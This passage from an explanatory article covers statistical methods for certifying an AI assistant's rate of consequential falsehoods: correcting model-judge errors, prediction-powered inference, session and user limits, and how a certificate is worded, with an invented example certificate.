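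According to their analysis, using the correction with a judge that has 99% sensitivity and specificity beats having people label the same number of responses only if the true rate is above about 1.04%. For the example judge, the threshold is about 1.4%. In their test on human preferences between chatbot answers, none of seven model judges was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, although one was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

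*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written peer reviews, accounts for both clustering and judge error. Its judge, GPT-5.4, decided whether pairs of items from different reviews were similar. On pairs with known labels, it correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs (sensitivity) and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs (specificity). The study drew whole papers at random, drew new values for the judge's two error rates, and corrected for judge error, repeating this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results formed the confidence interval. For a falsehood rate, the evaluator could draw users instead of papers. But a calibration sample this small, with three false alarms among 94 pairs, estimates specificity too imprecisely when falsehoods are rare.

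The peer-review study also had to assume that the error rates were constant across 65,704 pairs. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that this assumption can fail badly when an evaluator reuses a judge's error rates for another model. Fiedler measures a judge by Youden's *J* (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, one judge had a *J* of 0.38 for answers from one model and 0.09 for answers from another. In one comparison, reusing the error rates produced a confident conclusion that the worse model was better.

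Small changes in the judge's error rate matter when falsehoods are rare. Suppose an update makes the model's answers slightly harder to check, so that the judge's specificity falls from 99% to 98.5%. An evaluator who still uses the old figure will estimate that 1.6% of responses are false when the true rate is 1.0%. The certifier therefore has to measure the judge's errors again for each version of the system.

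### Combining human and model labels

In prediction-powered inference (PPI), a model judge labels a large sample, and people label a smaller one drawn at random from the same sessions. The evaluator takes the judge's rate on the large sample and subtracts the amount by which the judge's rate exceeds the human labelers' rate on the small one. This doesn't require knowing the judge's sensitivity or specificity.

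For example, suppose the judge flags 17.4% of a very large sample of sessions. People label 500 other sessions and find 50 exposed, or 10.0%, while the judge flags 92 of the same 500, or 18.4%. The judge overcounted by 8.4 percentage points, so the PPI estimate is 17.4 − 8.4, or 9.0%. This is lower than the 10.0% that people found because the judge flagged a larger share of the 500 sessions than of the large sample, which suggests that the 500 contained more falsehoods than usual.

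This adjustment is too strong if many flags are false alarms. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies it by a number *λ*, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. The best value for the example judge is about 0.5, which gives an estimate of 9.5%. If *λ* is 0, the evaluator uses only the human labels.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the variance of each method. The table applies its formulas to a judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity that labels an unlimited number of responses. Each entry is the method's variance divided by the variance from using the same human labels alone, so a value below 1 means the judge helps.

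| True rate per response | Rogan–Gladen | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 12.6 | 10.0 | 0.93 |
| 1% | 1.36 | 1.09 | 0.58 |
| 5% | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

At a 1% falsehood rate, PPI++ with 580 human labels is about as precise as 1,000 human labels alone. At 0.1%, it saves only 7% of the labels, because there are about 11 times as many false alarms as real falsehoods. PPI++ also works on whole sessions, and it reduces the variance by about 40% for the example's 10-response sessions.

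PPI requires the human-labelled sample to have the same falsehood rate as the service, apart from chance. Lee and colleagues show that it is biased otherwise, while the Rogan–Gladen correction stays accurate as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. Suppose an evaluator gathers difficult cases, 5% of them false, to learn about the judge's mistakes. PPI would estimate a rate of 1.4% for a service where 1% of responses are false.

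The usual confidence intervals for these methods also rely on large-sample approximations, which are weakest when the human sample contains few falsehoods. For a strict limit, having people label everything and using the exact bound is safer. A model judge can still flag suspicious responses, and having people check those removes most false alarms, but this doesn't show how many falsehoods the judge missed. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.05% of unflagged responses are false, people would have to check about 6,000 of them and find no falsehoods.

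Human reviewers also make mistakes. If they raise no false alarms but miss one exposed session in ten, the evaluator has to divide the bound by 0.9, which raises it from 0.87% to 0.97%.

### What a limit means for each response

If errors are independent, a developer can work out how accurate each response must be to meet a session or user limit by solving the simple formula for the rate per response.

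| Claim | Responses per session or user | Highest rate per response |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1% of sessions | 10 | 0.10% |
| At most 1% of sessions | Running example's mix, average 5.7 | 0.18% |
| At most 1% of users a week | Running example's mix, average 14.6 | 0.07% |
| At most 1% of users a week | 200 | 0.005% |

The last row allows one false response in 20,000. Testing that claim directly would require labelling all 200 responses that each of 299 people received in a week, 59,800 in total, and finding no falsehoods.

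These conversions hold only if responses are false independently of one another. If some sessions are riskier than others, with a correlation of 0.2 within sessions, about 0.19% of responses could be false before 1% of 10-response sessions were exposed. A service that meets the 0.10% response limit also meets the session limit, because the share of exposed sessions can't exceed the average number of false responses per session. But a service that exceeds the response limit may still meet the session limit, so the evaluator has to count exposed sessions to find out.

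A limit on the first-falsehood hazard is more useful. If the hazard is at most 0.1% at every turn, at most 1.0% of 10-turn sessions contain a falsehood, however the errors depend on one another. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) starts from a similar bound for harmful output and then looks for tighter ones. Its starting bound uses the lowest chance of a safe response in any state of the conversation.

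*How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, by Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, already uses confidence intervals to bound the probability that a conversation contains at least one harmful response.

### Wording the certificate

NIST's risk management framework defines reliability as performing as required "for a given time interval, under given conditions" (quoted in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, 2026). A certificate therefore has to state both the period and the conditions. It should also disclose its statistical assumptions, as Keller and colleagues recommend for benchmark results. A statement about an invented assistant might read as follows.

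> Between 2 and 8 November 2026, at most 1% of eligible sessions with Example Assistant 4.1 showed the user a consequential falsehood (95% confidence). Eligible sessions are English text conversations by logged-in adults in the United States who let the company study their data. They make up an estimated 70% of all sessions. The result applies to version 4.1 with web search and the system instructions of 28 October. A session contains at least one new response and ends when the user has been inactive in all threads for 30 minutes, excluding time the assistant spends working. It counts as exposed if any response contains a falsehood that is consequential under version 2 of the certifier's rules, even if the assistant later retracts it. The certifier drew 1,049 sessions at random, each from a different user. Two human reviewers with web access labelled all 6,006 responses, and a third settled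 disagreements. They found four exposed sessions (0.4%) and left none undecided. The exact one-sided upper bound is 0.87%, or 0.97% if the reviewers missed one exposed session in ten. The certifier fixed the rules and the sample size in advance and made no earlier attempt. This certificate expires on 8 February 2027, or as soon as the company changes the model, its instructions or its search tool.

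The bound describes one week in November. Applying it until February assumes that neither the service nor its users change much, and no confidence level accounts for the chance that this assumption is wrong. A short expiry is sensible because Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour could vary considerably while a single model was in use.

A claim about users needs a separate sample of users. If the certifier drew 1,000 of the week's users and found that 87 had been exposed, the statement would be "at most 10.3% of users in the week", again with 95% confidence.

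Readers can spot many defective certificates from the wording alone. The signs include:

- a percentage that could refer to claims, responses, sessions or users
- a share of users with no window, or a share of sessions with no rule for where a session ends
- "no falsehoods found" without a sample size (50 clean sessions are compatible with a rate of 5.8%)
- labels for only some of the responses in each session, such as the last one
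- a session or user rate that the developer calculated from a response rate
- a number of sessions without the number of users they came from
- a model judge's raw count, or a correction based on its errors with another model
- a sample size chosen after seeing results, or silence about earlier attempts
- excluded products, users or undecided sessions with no estimate of how many there were
- a product name without a version, or no expiry date
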